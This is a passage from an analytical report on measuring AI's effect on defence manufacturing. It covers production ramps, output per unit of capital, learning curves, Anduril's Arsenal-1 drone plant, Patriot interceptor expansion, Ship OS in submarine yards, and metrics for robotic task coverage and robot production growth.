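A firm can easily make its ramp to full output look shorter. It may announce a plant months after approving the money, or lower the planned rate when it falls behind. Analysts should therefore record the planned rate on the day the firm approves the money. They should treat the ramp as finished only when the plant has met that rate for a fixed period, with no more rejects than planned. Three months would suit a missile plant, since workers may have one good month only because they finished a backlog of half-built missiles.

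### The five parts of a ramp

| Part | How AI could shorten it | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Draws the layout, prepares permit applications and schedules the building crews | Pouring concrete, connecting power, waiting for permits |
| Equipment delivery | Redesigns the process around machines that are in stock or second-hand | The toolmaker's backlog |
| Installation | Simulates the line beforehand, so that machines fit the first time | Lifting, wiring and aligning |
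| Process qualification | Picks fewer and more informative trial batches, and drafts the records | Making the batches, curing propellant, running required tests |
| Climb in yield and speed | Traces defects to their causes, rebalances the work and guides new staff | Building enough units to learn from |

AI can probably help most in the last two parts, where engineers spend much of their time working out why a process goes wrong. It can help less while a firm waits for machines, including robots, to be built.

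Some stages overlap, so AI shortens the total time only if it speeds up stages on the critical path, the longest chain of stages that must happen in order. Suppose a firm needs 14 months to build a hall and 18 months to get its machines, which it orders on the first day. Installation then takes 3 months, qualification 6 and the climb to full output 12, for a total of 39 months. If AI halves the time for qualification and the climb to full output, the total falls to 30 months. Halving construction time saves nothing, because the hall would stand empty until the machines arrived. If AI finds substitute machines that arrive in 12 months, the total falls by only 4 months, because installation must still wait for the hall.

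### Output per unit of installed capital

The output of a running plant depends on four things:

output = lines × uptime × yield ÷ cycle time

Uptime is the share of all hours that a line runs, yield is the share of units that pass inspection, and cycle time is the time between units while the line runs.

Total output alone can't show whether a factory improved its planning and control or just added machinery. Suppose a plant has two lines, each of which runs for half of the 720 hours in a month and makes a missile every four hours. If 80 percent of the missiles pass, the plant makes 144 good missiles a month. If better planning and control raise uptime to 60 percent and the share that pass to 95 percent, and cut the time per missile to three hours, output rises to 274. But the firm could have reached 288 by buying two more identical lines, without improving how any of them run.

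*Output per unit of installed capital* distinguishes the two cases. It is the number of good units made in a period, divided by the cost of replacing the buildings and machines. If the two lines cost $100 million, the better-run plant goes from 1.4 to 2.7 missiles a month per million dollars, while the plant that bought more lines stays at 1.4. This ratio is a better indicator of AI's effect than total output, which also rises when a company adds buildings, or ramp duration, which can fall because a toolmaker happened to have a machine in stock.

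Two things can distort the ratio of output to capital. Adding a second shift raises it by increasing uptime, even if planning hasn't improved, so analysts should also measure output per scheduled hour. The ratio also dips at the start of any expansion, because a half-installed line counts as capital but produces nothing.

Outsourcing is harder to correct for. *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026), testimony from the Congressional Budget Office, reports that more than 20 companies do outsourced work for the two yards that build US submarines. One of them builds small sections, fits them out and sends them to the main yard by barge. A yard that outsources a fifth of its work may finish more boats per dollar of its own equipment even if the industry as a whole produces no more per dollar of equipment, so the calculation has to include the suppliers'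 capital too.

Companies rarely publish both their output and the capital they used to produce it. State of Connecticut's *Groton-based submarine manufacturer Electric Boat sees exceptional revenue growth in late 2025* quotes Danny Deep, the president of General Dynamics, as saying that Electric Boat produced 13 percent more submarine tonnage than the year before. Deep attributes the increase to several years of heavy investment. If that investment had enlarged the yard's capital by 20 percent, output per unit of capital would have fallen by about 6 percent.

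### Lower starts and steeper curves

Part of the climb to full output comes from practice. Engineers usually describe it with a *learning curve*:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

T(n) is the labour hours that the nth unit takes, and b sets how quickly the hours fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). On an "80 percent curve" that factor is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. The hundredth unit then takes 100^(−0.32), or 23 percent, of the first unit's hours. On a 70 percent curve, b is about 0.51 and the hundredth unit takes 9 percent.

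AI could steepen the curve or lower its starting point:

| Unit | Hours on an 80% curve | Hours on a 70% curve | Hours on an 80% curve that starts at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10th | 477 | 306 | 238 |
| 100th | 227 | 94 | 114 |
| 1,000th | 108 | 29 | 54 |

A lower start suggests that AI helped before production began, by making the design easier to assemble or the work instructions clearer. A steeper curve suggests that AI helps the factory learn more from each unit, for example by linking a bad weld to the batch of steel used. The steeper curve is worth more than the lower start from the 37th unit on, so a state that wants thousands of missiles benefits more from a steeper curve.

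If AI removes the obvious problems before the first unit is built, the factory has less to learn afterwards. The learning curve may then look flatter even though every unit takes fewer hours.

Moving production to a new site causes a similar confusion. Suppose a firm has built ten drones at its old plant and starts again at a new one with workers it trained at the old. The first drone from the new plant is the eleventh the firm has built, so on an 80 percent curve it takes 46 percent of the hours the firm's first drone took. An outsider could mistake this for an unusually fast start. The next drone takes only 3 percent fewer hours than the one before it, whereas a true second unit would take 20 percent fewer.

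Plants can also lose skills as experienced workers leave. The Navy had taken delivery of 24 Virginia-class attack submarines by 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War. On an 80 percent curve, the 24th should take about 36 percent of the first boat's labour hours. But Labs reports that attack submarines took five to six years to build in the 2000s and take nine to ten now. Build times in years aren't directly comparable with labour hours, and some newer boats have an extra section for missiles. Still, a generation of experienced workers has retired or soon will, and the yards lose their skills unless somebody teaches their replacements. AI coaching for new welders might restore some of those skills.

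### Arsenal-1

Anduril promotes Arsenal-1, its plant in Pickaway County, Ohio, as a software-driven factory. Its first product is the YFQ-44A combat drone, also known as Fury. The company has met or beaten its early dates:

| Milestone | Announced | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start of production | July 2026 | March 2026 |
| First aircraft from the line | Summer 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| 50 aircraft a year | Initial goal, no date given | One aircraft shown by late July |
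| 150 aircraft a year | After hiring for more shifts, no date given | One aircraft shown by late July |
| Whole site complete | 2035 | Main building unfinished in July, second still a shell |

Air Force Times reported the original July target, and WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) described the state of the buildings. Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead* reported that by January 2026 Anduril had moved the start up to the second quarter.

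WYSU counts 18 months from the announcement to the first aircraft. That is quick, but the ramp continues until Arsenal-1 sustains its planned rate. Outsiders can't yet tell how close the factory is to that rate. In March, Anduril declined to tell reporters how many of the drones it had built or had under contract.

Software doesn't seem to be the main reason for the quick start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a nearly empty hall where about 30 people assemble the aircraft at 22 stations. John Malone, Anduril's head of production for such aircraft, called the line "automation-free to start". The company avoids big fixed equipment such as gantry cranes and test rigs, which shortens the equipment delivery and installation stages of the ramp. The company also says that 94 percent of the aircraft's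 components are commercially available, including a business-jet engine. None of these choices requires AI, although AI may have helped to plan the line.

The number of aircraft on a production line equals the rate at which they leave it multiplied by the time each one spends there. If the line had an aircraft at each of its 22 stations and finished 50 a year, each aircraft would spend 22/50 of a year on it, or about 160 days. The first Ohio aircraft took about 126 days, which is fast enough for 50 a year if Anduril can fill every station with an aircraft, its parts and a crew. That condition is demanding, because the first aircraft could have had most of the 30 workers to itself. Anduril planned to have 250 people at the site by the end of 2026.

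At 150 a year, each aircraft could spend only about 54 days on the line. Running three shifts instead of one would cut 126 days to 42 without any improvement in the work itself. IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* reports Anduril's claim that the line can make up to 150 a year "in its current configuration", which is consistent with adding shifts, since the stations would stay the same and more people would work at them. Arsenal-1 could therefore triple its output per unit of capital without AI. To measure AI's contribution, an analyst would need the labour hours for each aircraft in the order they were built, starting with the first one from California, where FlightGlobal reports that low-rate production took place until March.

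How quickly output rises may also depend on orders. The Air Force did not choose the aircraft for production until June 2026, three months after the line started, and in March Anduril did not have orders for anywhere near 150 a year.

### Tripling the output of an interceptor

The plan to raise production capacity for the PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot interceptor, from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030 is a more conventional case. If capacity grew by the same percentage each year for four years, it would reach roughly 810, 1,100 and 1,480 in the first three. Observers could compare actual capacity with these figures each year, though factories tend to add capacity in jumps when a new line opens.

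Running the existing plant better could supply only part of the increase. Suppose the line now runs 70 percent of the time and 90 percent of its interceptors pass. Perfect uptime and yield would raise output from 600 to about 950. Reaching 2,000 would then take more than twice as many lines, or a cycle time less than half as long. The Pentagon's plan includes new factories.

The long lead times that CSIS reports would also delay any effect of AI on deliveries. A missile due at the end of 2030 had to be ordered by September 2026 at the longest lead time, 51 months, but could be ordered as late as November 2028 at the shortest, 25 months. Deliveries in 2027 will therefore mostly reflect orders from 2025 or earlier and show little effect from AI tools that suppliers bought in 2026. Quoted lead times for new orders should show an effect sooner.

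A shortage of Chinese rare-earth magnets would limit output no matter how well the assembly plant ran. AI could stretch the supply a little by reducing scrap. A magnet shop that threw away one piece in ten would get 11 percent more good magnets from the same material if it threw away none. Any larger increase would require a new design or a new source.

Reaching 2,000 with only half of the planned new lines would be much better evidence that AI had helped than reaching it with all of them.

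### Ship OS and the Virginia class

Submarines are the clearest case so far of a task becoming much faster while output stays slow. Ship OS is the Palantir system that the Navy is also installing in some of the yards where maintenance delays fell. In trials, it cut a 160-hour planning task to under 10 minutes, a speed-up of at least 960 times. In October 2026, ten months after the Navy announced the system, Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck* still put Virginia-class output at 1.1 to 1.2 boats a year.

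The Navy needs 2.0 Virginia-class submarines a year. According to UK Defence Journal, the production rate was about 1.85 a year before the pandemic. It was 1.13 in 2024, and Labs gives an average of 1.1 for the two years to April 2026, so allowing for rounding, the rate has not changed since 2024.

These rates apparently measure how much work the yards get through on all the boats under construction. They don't count deliveries. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, Oakley's (2026) testimony for GAO, reports that the Navy accepted two Virginia-class boats in 2025, both more than three years late, although the yards were working at a pace of one a year that June. The rate is more useful than deliveries for judging whether AI is speeding up production, because a submarine begun in December 2025 won't be ready until about 2035, but a yard that worked faster on its unfinished boats could raise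 the rate much sooner.

The time saved on planning is tiny compared with the labour needed to build submarines. The Maritime Executive reports that the early trials saved "hundreds of hours" of labour on scheduling and material reviews. Even 1,000 hours would be about 0.003 percent of the nearly 29 million hours that went into submarine construction over the past year.

Fast planning could matter far more for its effect on other workers than for the planners' time it saves. Suppose a valve arrives late, leaving 40 fitters in one compartment with nothing to do. If a planner needs four weeks to make a new schedule, many of those fitters may wait or do work that someone later has to undo. If it takes ten minutes, the foreman can move them the same morning. But a new schedule can't help if every remaining job needs the valve. Yards would have to record idle hours and their causes to show which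 situation is more common.

#### Whether too little time has passed

Ten months is a short trial, and the software had reached only part of the industry. The supplier Keel joined in March 2026. Naval News' *Keel Joins Palantir and U.S. Navy in ShipOS Initiative* (2026) says the rollout to more than 100 suppliers was still to come. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* reports that the Navy planned to keep expanding the programme through 2026.

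A partial rollout may barely increase output. Suppose a hull section needs 20 parts from 20 suppliers, and each part has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time. The chance that all 20 arrive on time is only 36 percent. Making one supplier perfect raises that to 38 percent, while improving all 20 to 99 percent raises it to 82 percent. According to Labs, about 70 percent of the firms that supply critical submarine components have no competitor, so a shipyard can't switch to a faster supplier for those parts.

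Around the time of his nomination hearing in July 2025, Navy Admiral Daryl Caudle wrote that existing investments would take "several years" to bring production up to the required rate, Janes reported.

The flat rate is therefore weak evidence against Ship OS. If an analyst thought a flat first year was 85 percent likely with software that works and 95 percent likely with software that doesn't, seeing one would lower the odds that the software works by only about a tenth. Another two flat years after a full rollout would be stronger evidence. Electric Boat and Newport News, the yards that build the boats, have also had the software longer than most, since they took part in the trials before December 2025.

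#### Targets that outsiders could check

Supplier lead times should change before the build rate does. The only public target with numbers is to cut the valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10. DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir 'ShipOS' partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025) describes a "shared-savings" contract that ties Palantir's pay to results, so someone must be measuring them. But the Navy and Palantir haven't published a result for the valve. Keel's stated aims, such as greater "overall execution velocity", are too vague for an outsider to check.

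Another test will come around December 2027, when the two-year contract ends and suppliers are supposed to start paying for the software themselves, according to Breaking Defense. If most of them do, they presumably find it useful, though it may be cutting their office costs rather than helping to finish submarines sooner.

#### Other reasons the rate could rise

If the production rate for Virginia-class submarines starts to rise in 2027, there will be many possible explanations besides AI. The Navy has paid for higher wages, and one shipbuilder told GAO that recruitment and retention had already improved. A nearby Coast Guard yard told GAO that it had lost several workers in two weeks to a yard that had raised its pay, so some of the workers one yard gains may come from other yards.

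New orders are another cause. Defense One's *HII CEO touts productivity gains* (2026) reports that production at HII, which owns the Newport News yard, rose in 2025, before Ship OS was official. Its chief executive, Christopher Kastner, warned that schedules could slip without new submarine contracts by the middle of 2026. The contracts came on 29 July. General Dynamics (2026) announced $42.1 billion for nine more Virginia-class boats and $29.5 billion for five Columbia-class missile submarines, plus support for shipyard infrastructure.

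The Columbia boats also use the same yards and welders, so Virginia output alone understates what the yards produce. Electric Boat's tonnage rose 13 percent in 2025, while hours spent on submarine construction rose by nearly a third over roughly the past year. These figures cover different periods and perhaps different yards, but if they are comparable, each hour of work produced about 14 percent less tonnage, as one might expect when many of the workers are new.

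The government will struggle to work this out. It has put more than $10 billion into the submarine industry since 2018, but the Pentagon had recorded the starting level, the expected result and progress towards it for only a few of the 15 largest investments GAO reviewed. The files for a $254 million improvement to one builder's facilities contained no monthly or quarterly updates.

### Ramp results that would separate the views

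If a new missile plant reached and sustained its planned production rate within a year of the decision to build it, that would be strong evidence that intelligence is the binding constraint. An analyst might put the chance of seeing such a plant within five years at 40 percent if intelligence is the constraint and 4 percent if physical throughput is, a likelihood ratio of ten. To count, the plant would have to start without a finished building or machines already in place, and its missiles would have to pass the same acceptance tests as before. A converted car factory wouldn't count, and neither would a line like Arsenal-1's, which is quick to set up because it has so little equipment.

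The strongest evidence for the physical view would be a group of plants that had good AI, full order books and enough money but still took three years or more to reach full output. Their records would show that qualification and yield improvement had become much faster, while the wait for machines and materials had stayed the same. Adding 50 percent more equipment would raise missile output by about 50 percent. If this pattern is 80 percent likely under the physical view and 20 percent likely under the other, finding it favours the physical view by four to one. Long ramps without such records would be much weaker evidence, since slow permits or late contracts could also cause them.

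Submarine production may offer another test of whether software raises output. Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*, reports that Anduril will build Arsenal-2 in Baltimore County, Maryland, to help make attack submarines. Shephard puts Anduril's own commitment at $3.7 billion, with up to $2.9 billion more from the Navy in payments tied to production. Such a large investment in a new yard by a company known for its software suggests that it sees a shortage of physical capacity, though it may also want to avoid the habits of the old yards. If the Virginia rate rises well above 1.2 before Arsenal-2 and other new capacity open, and rises most where suppliers have used Ship OS longest, the software probably deserves some of the credit. If the rate stays flat until the new capacity opens and then rises roughly in proportion, a shortage of facilities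 and workers was probably holding production back.

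## How much of the physical work robots do

People still assemble the drones at Anduril's Ohio plant by hand. *Robotic task coverage* would show how far that changes. It is the share of physical production work, weighted by labour time, that machines do without a person stepping in:

coverage = sum of (h × c) ÷ sum of h

For each task, h is the time people would take to do it, and c is the fraction that machines do unaided. Suppose a missile takes 400 hours of machining, 300 of assembly, 200 of inspection and 100 of wiring. Machines do 90 percent of the machining, 10 percent of the assembly, 50 percent of the inspection and none of the wiring. That comes to 490 of the 1,000 hours, so coverage is 49 percent. A simple average of the four percentages would give 38 percent, because it would weight all four tasks equally even though machining takes four times as long as wiring.

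The hours have to come from a fixed starting year. If analysts took them from this year's timesheets, any task that robots had taken over completely would show no human hours and drop out of the calculation. Coverage would then look low however many robots the plant bought.

Coverage also includes older automation. An arm that repeats one programmed weld counts as much as an AI-controlled robot, so a car factory might have high coverage without any recent AI. AI's contribution is easier to see in tasks that no machine could do in the starting year.

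### Four different claims about a robot

When a company says its robot can do a task, it may mean that the robot did it once, that it does it reliably, that it matches a worker's speed and cost, or that many robots do it every day. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, a review from early 2026, has examples of each:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Shown once | A robot from the firm Physical Intelligence opened a lock with a key, about five times slower than a person |
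| Done reliably | A research robot plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100 percent success, at 27 seconds each |
| Done at worker speed and cost | Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which is on sale, unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than people do |
| Deployed at scale | Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, though most have limited autonomy |

Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time on the group of challenge tasks that included the key. Most of the demonstrations that Epoch AI reviewed involved robots trained for one task in one place. Epoch AI considers the difficulty of transferring skills to other tasks and places a bigger obstacle than speed, although robots are typically three to ten times slower than people.

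A high success rate on each step can be too low for a whole product. If an assembly has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it completes only 37 percent of assemblies without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes 90 percent.

### Interventions, speed and setup time

Three other measures help show how much human work a robot replaces. *Interventions per hour* is the number of times a person has to correct, reset or take over the robot during an hour of scheduled work. *Relative cycle time* is the robot's time per good unit divided by a trained worker's. *Setup time* runs from the decision to give the robot a new task until the robot does it at the required rate and quality.

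Interventions and cycle time together give the labour saved in each hour that a robot works:

labour saved = 1/r − v × m

Here r is the relative cycle time, v the number of interventions per hour, and m the hours a person spends on each one. A robot that takes twice as long as a worker and needs two six-minute interventions an hour saves 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 hours of human work for each hour it runs. If a person has to watch it full time, it adds a net half hour of human work for each hour it runs.

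The time staff spend minding robots has reduced the labour that robots save. Hu (2026), in *给机器人算“绩效”*, reports that AGIBOT, a Chinese company that leads the world in humanoid shipments, began its deployments with one minder per robot, later had one for every three, and wants one for every ten by the end of 2026. If the robots worked at half a person's speed, one minder per robot would lose half an hour of labour for every hour a robot worked. One minder for three robots would save 0.17 hours, and one for ten would save 0.4.

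In October AGIBOT (2026) proposed a measure of productive robot work called Worken, which multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a person's. The result is roughly the hours of human work replaced, so dividing it by the total hours of physical work in a plant would give something close to coverage. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, points out that companies may count hours when a robot was switched on but overheating or waiting for a reset, and that the comparison with a person depends on how narrowly they define the task. The largest total that Hu reports, 33,480 Worken, came from 300 robots performing in the theme park, where it is hard to say what a person's output would be.

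Weapons makers build in smaller batches than carmakers, so setup time matters more to them. Suppose a robot needs 36 hours of setup for a task that takes half an hour per missile. For a batch of 2,000 missiles, setup adds less than 4 percent to the 1,000 hours of work. For a batch of 20, people would finish the 10 hours of work before the robot was ready.

### What working robots have done so far

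The companies' reports contain many hours and units but few intervention rates:

| Robot | Task | Amount of work | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit | Mostly moving containers | More than 65,000 hours at nine sites | Not published |
| AGIBOT's G2 | Handling tablets on a production line | More than 140 hours in total | "Minimal", with no number |
| DYNA Robotics' DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | More than 850 napkins in 24 hours | None |

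Digit, a two-legged robot from the American firm Agility Robotics, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. Agility testified to the US Senate that its customers share a need for repetitive material handling. Digit's 65,000 hours equal about a year of full-time work for 31 people, but it did less work than they would have if it is slower than a person.

The best-documented site is a Georgia warehouse belonging to the logistics company GXO, where Agility's Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 containers since 2024. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports about 98 percent accuracy there while the robots are on task. But nobody has published how many containers each robot moves per hour, how often the robots are out of service or what share of tasks needs a person. Even the number of robots at a site can be uncertain. The parts maker Schaeffler says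 three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides show eight.

The robots could be cheap or expensive depending on those missing figures. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives a planned price of about $8,500 a month for the next version of Digit. That is $14 an hour if the robot runs 20 hours every day, but $49 if it runs 40 hours a week. If it works at half a person's speed, replacing an hour of human work would cost twice as much, before setup and supervision. GXO's chief executive says that its humanoids haven't yet paid for themselves but that he expects them to in a couple of years.

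Other companies report similar limits. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) says that a Figure 02 humanoid ran for 1,250 hours at BMW over about ten months, or about 125 hours a month, fewer than a full-time worker would work. It also says that UBTech's Walker S2, a Chinese factory humanoid, is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a person on selected tasks. VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* attributes a similar figure to UBTech itself.

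AGIBOT's results with the G2 are much better, though the published figures are hard to reconcile. According to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), each operation takes 18 to 20 seconds and the line completes 310 products an hour. One robot handling one tablet at a time could complete at most 200, so either several robots share the work or each handles more than one tablet at once. CnTechPost reports no human intervention, but the company's release, carried by AAP, describes it as "minimal". The release also gives a success rate of over 99.9 percent, which at 310 units an hour could still mean a failure about every three hours.

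AGIBOT says that the G2 joined the production line within 36 hours and needs at most four hours of retraining when the product changes. If retraining is as quick for less similar products, robots could become practical for much smaller batches.

Even a short error-free run can be good evidence of a robot's reliability, because factory tasks repeat so often. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot from the firm PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks without an error. By the zero-failure rule used for missile flights, that shows 99.9 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The calculation assumes that the tasks were independent and that the company didn't publish only the results from its best day. It also doesn't establish how reliable the robot will be next month, when parts may come from another supplier or a gripper may have worn down.

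Robots' performance in unfamiliar places is improving from a low level. The humanoid maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robot. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the model completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. A factory can keep its parts and lighting far more uniform than a home can, but a plant that often switches between products needs some of the same adaptability.

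### The work an automated economy would need

The share of physical work that robots do could rise quickly if only a small part of production required skilled manual work. Binder's forecast of an economy that copies itself assumes that robots can replace every worker. In 2026 he also estimated what those robots would have to do.

Binder began with the economy in his growth model, which makes mainly machinery, buildings and materials, and listed the occupations it would employ. He then used O*NET, the US government's database of what workers do, to break each occupation into activities. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and assigned it to one of several categories. Robotic task coverage counts only physical work, so the last column leaves out the work that is unnecessary or could be remote:

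| Kind of work | Share of all labour | Share of the physical part |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | About 53% | Left out |
| Operating machines such as cranes | 6% | 13% |
| Perceiving and measuring | 8% | 17% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% | 70% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32 percent is outdoors or elsewhere in the field, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair is therefore only about 6 percent of all labour.

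Binder expects factory work to be the easiest to automate. Industrial arms already have more force and precision than people, but engineers have to plan every motion, which can cost several times as much as the arm. An AI that could work out the motions itself would remove most of that cost. He thinks most work on building sites is coarse and heavy enough for machines, though he didn't grade it task by task. Repair is harder because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places. He guesses that if people had to automate everything with today's hardware, they would fail at a few percent of tasks.

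These shares depend on several judgement calls. One is to weight activities by how many people do them, not by how long they spend on them. A technician might spend most of her day on one manual activity and the rest on three desk activities, and counting the four equally would make her job look only a quarter manual.

Each activity also gets a single label. *Stable Geometry, Reversing Poles* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits 1,961 O*NET activities into 15,817 smaller actions, about eight each. Installing a pump, for example, could include reading a drawing, lifting the pump and tightening a bolt by feel. Labeling that job "manual" would overstate the dexterity most of it requires, while labeling an inspection "perceiving" could leave out the work of opening a panel.

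The 33 percent could also be far too high or too low for a missile plant, because its mix of occupations is different. Binder's economy builds mines, roads and power plants, whereas a missile plant does little field work and a lot of careful assembly. Analysts could apply the same method to the plant's own job list, using timesheets to weight each job.

### Whether the last task in twenty matters

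Binder's argument that output could grow twentyfold if one task in 20 stayed human depends on workers being able to switch to that task. If the task takes a share q of today's labour and a share p of the workforce can do it, output can grow by at most a factor of p/q. In a plant with 1,000 workers, 50 of whom wire missiles, q for wiring is 5 percent. Output there could grow up to twentyfold if all 1,000 workers can learn wiring, but only threefold if just 150 can.

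Training raises p, but it takes time. If each skilled worker could train two others a year, the 50 would become 150 after one year and 450 after two, and the whole workforce could do the job some time in the third year. The trainers would also produce less while training others. Binder, like Davidson and Hadshar, expects AI to guide people through unfamiliar manual work, which could shorten the training considerably. But even a delay of two or three years could take up most of the time a state has to outbuild a rival.

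Steps that must be done in order also limit speed, because the total time includes every step people still do. Suppose a missile needs 100 hours of work in a fixed order, and people do five of those hours. If robots do the other 95 hours of work ten times as fast, the missile takes 14.5 hours, about seven times faster. The plant can raise monthly output further by working on more missiles at once, if it has enough benches and people. Extra people can't speed up work in a submarine compartment that has room for only one fitter.

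Handovers can take more time than the human work itself. If the five hours of human work are split into five separate steps, and each missile waits three hours for a technician at each step, the waiting adds 15 hours. Safety rules could add further delays. Amazon's Vulcan picking robot, for example, works in an area without people, so a factory using such robots might have to stop them whenever a technician came in. A plant would therefore save a lot of time by grouping its human tasks together, even if people still did the same share of the work.

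### The argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, disputes that the remainder will be small, at least for humanoids. Brooks cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Brooks calls the vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

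Brooks starts with how much people rely on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Companies mostly train humanoids on video of people working, or on recordings of people controlling robots remotely, and neither captures much of what a hand feels. Brooks points out that AI learned speech and images from signals that engineers already knew how to record, compress and replay. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so he thinks more video won't solve the problem. In September 2025 he predicted that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

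The example of the woman with numbed fingers can also support the opposite view, because she did light the match. A robot that worked at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in five hours, which is more than half a shift. Binder adds that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Factories can also use machines that don't need hands, such as automatic screwdrivers that detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning.

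Recent results count somewhat against Brooks. His essay cites a list of fifteen household challenges for humanoids, and within months Physical Intelligence's robots had done most of them with cameras and simple grippers, though not reliably. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. If GXO's humanoids pay for themselves by 2028, his ten-year forecast will probably prove too pessimistic, although their work, moving containers, takes little dexterity.

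His objection is stronger for weapons already in production. A firm can design a new missile with parts that robots can align and plug together, and Binder expects new factories to do this. But a firm that redesigned an existing missile for robots would have to repeat at least some inspections and tests. During a sudden buildup, a state would probably want more of the missiles it had already qualified, which engineers designed for people to assemble by hand.

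Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely can show whether the robot needs better AI or better hardware to do a task. If the person can do the task through the robot's own cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the robot needs better AI. A failure is harder to interpret, because the controls may give the person too little sense of what the robot is touching.

### How fast robot production could grow

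Even capable robots would need factories to build them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report from April, estimated how many the world could make by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027:

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable yearly rate, end of 2030 | Plausible or ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
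| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

They also counted about 570,000 robotic arms, a number that has been doubling only every eight years. The forecasts assume that ordinary people run the expansion. It could go faster if robots helped build more robots or if AI managed the factories better.

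Part of the estimate comes from past emergencies. In the Second World War, the yearly growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and that of Soviet tank production from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European output of artillery shells went from flat to growing 1.7-fold a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise its growth to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

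The range depends on which cases count as comparable. It excludes synthetic rubber, where wartime growth went from almost nothing to 4.65-fold a year, and small piloted drones, where growth rose by a factor of only about 1.2. The historical method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The final estimate is lower because new factories and parts would take time.

A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Most parts are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million reducers of the planetary type a year. If no other industry used them, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids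 at six each, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Hands with many motors could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

Production in 2026 has roughly kept up with the earlier trend. HumanoidMegaHub, citing Counterpoint Research, reports that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the year so far. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which would mean a doubling roughly every seven months since 2025. Hu reports a much higher official forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids made in China alone this year, so the two figures may be based on different definitions.

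Few of these robots do factory work. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. The founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Orders for robots to do useful work are growing, but many depend on results. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports a four-year warehouse plan that will go ahead only if trials succeed.

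For an arms buildup, the number of robots may matter less than what they can do. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped this year each worked 20 hours a day at half a person's speed, they would do the work of about 47,500 people on eight-hour shifts. A government could send them to arms plants first, without waiting for millions more to be built. The physical view's prediction that a shortage of robots will keep coverage low in year five therefore looks doubtful for weapons, at least in a country that makes its own robots and reducers.

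### The most telling tasks in weapons work

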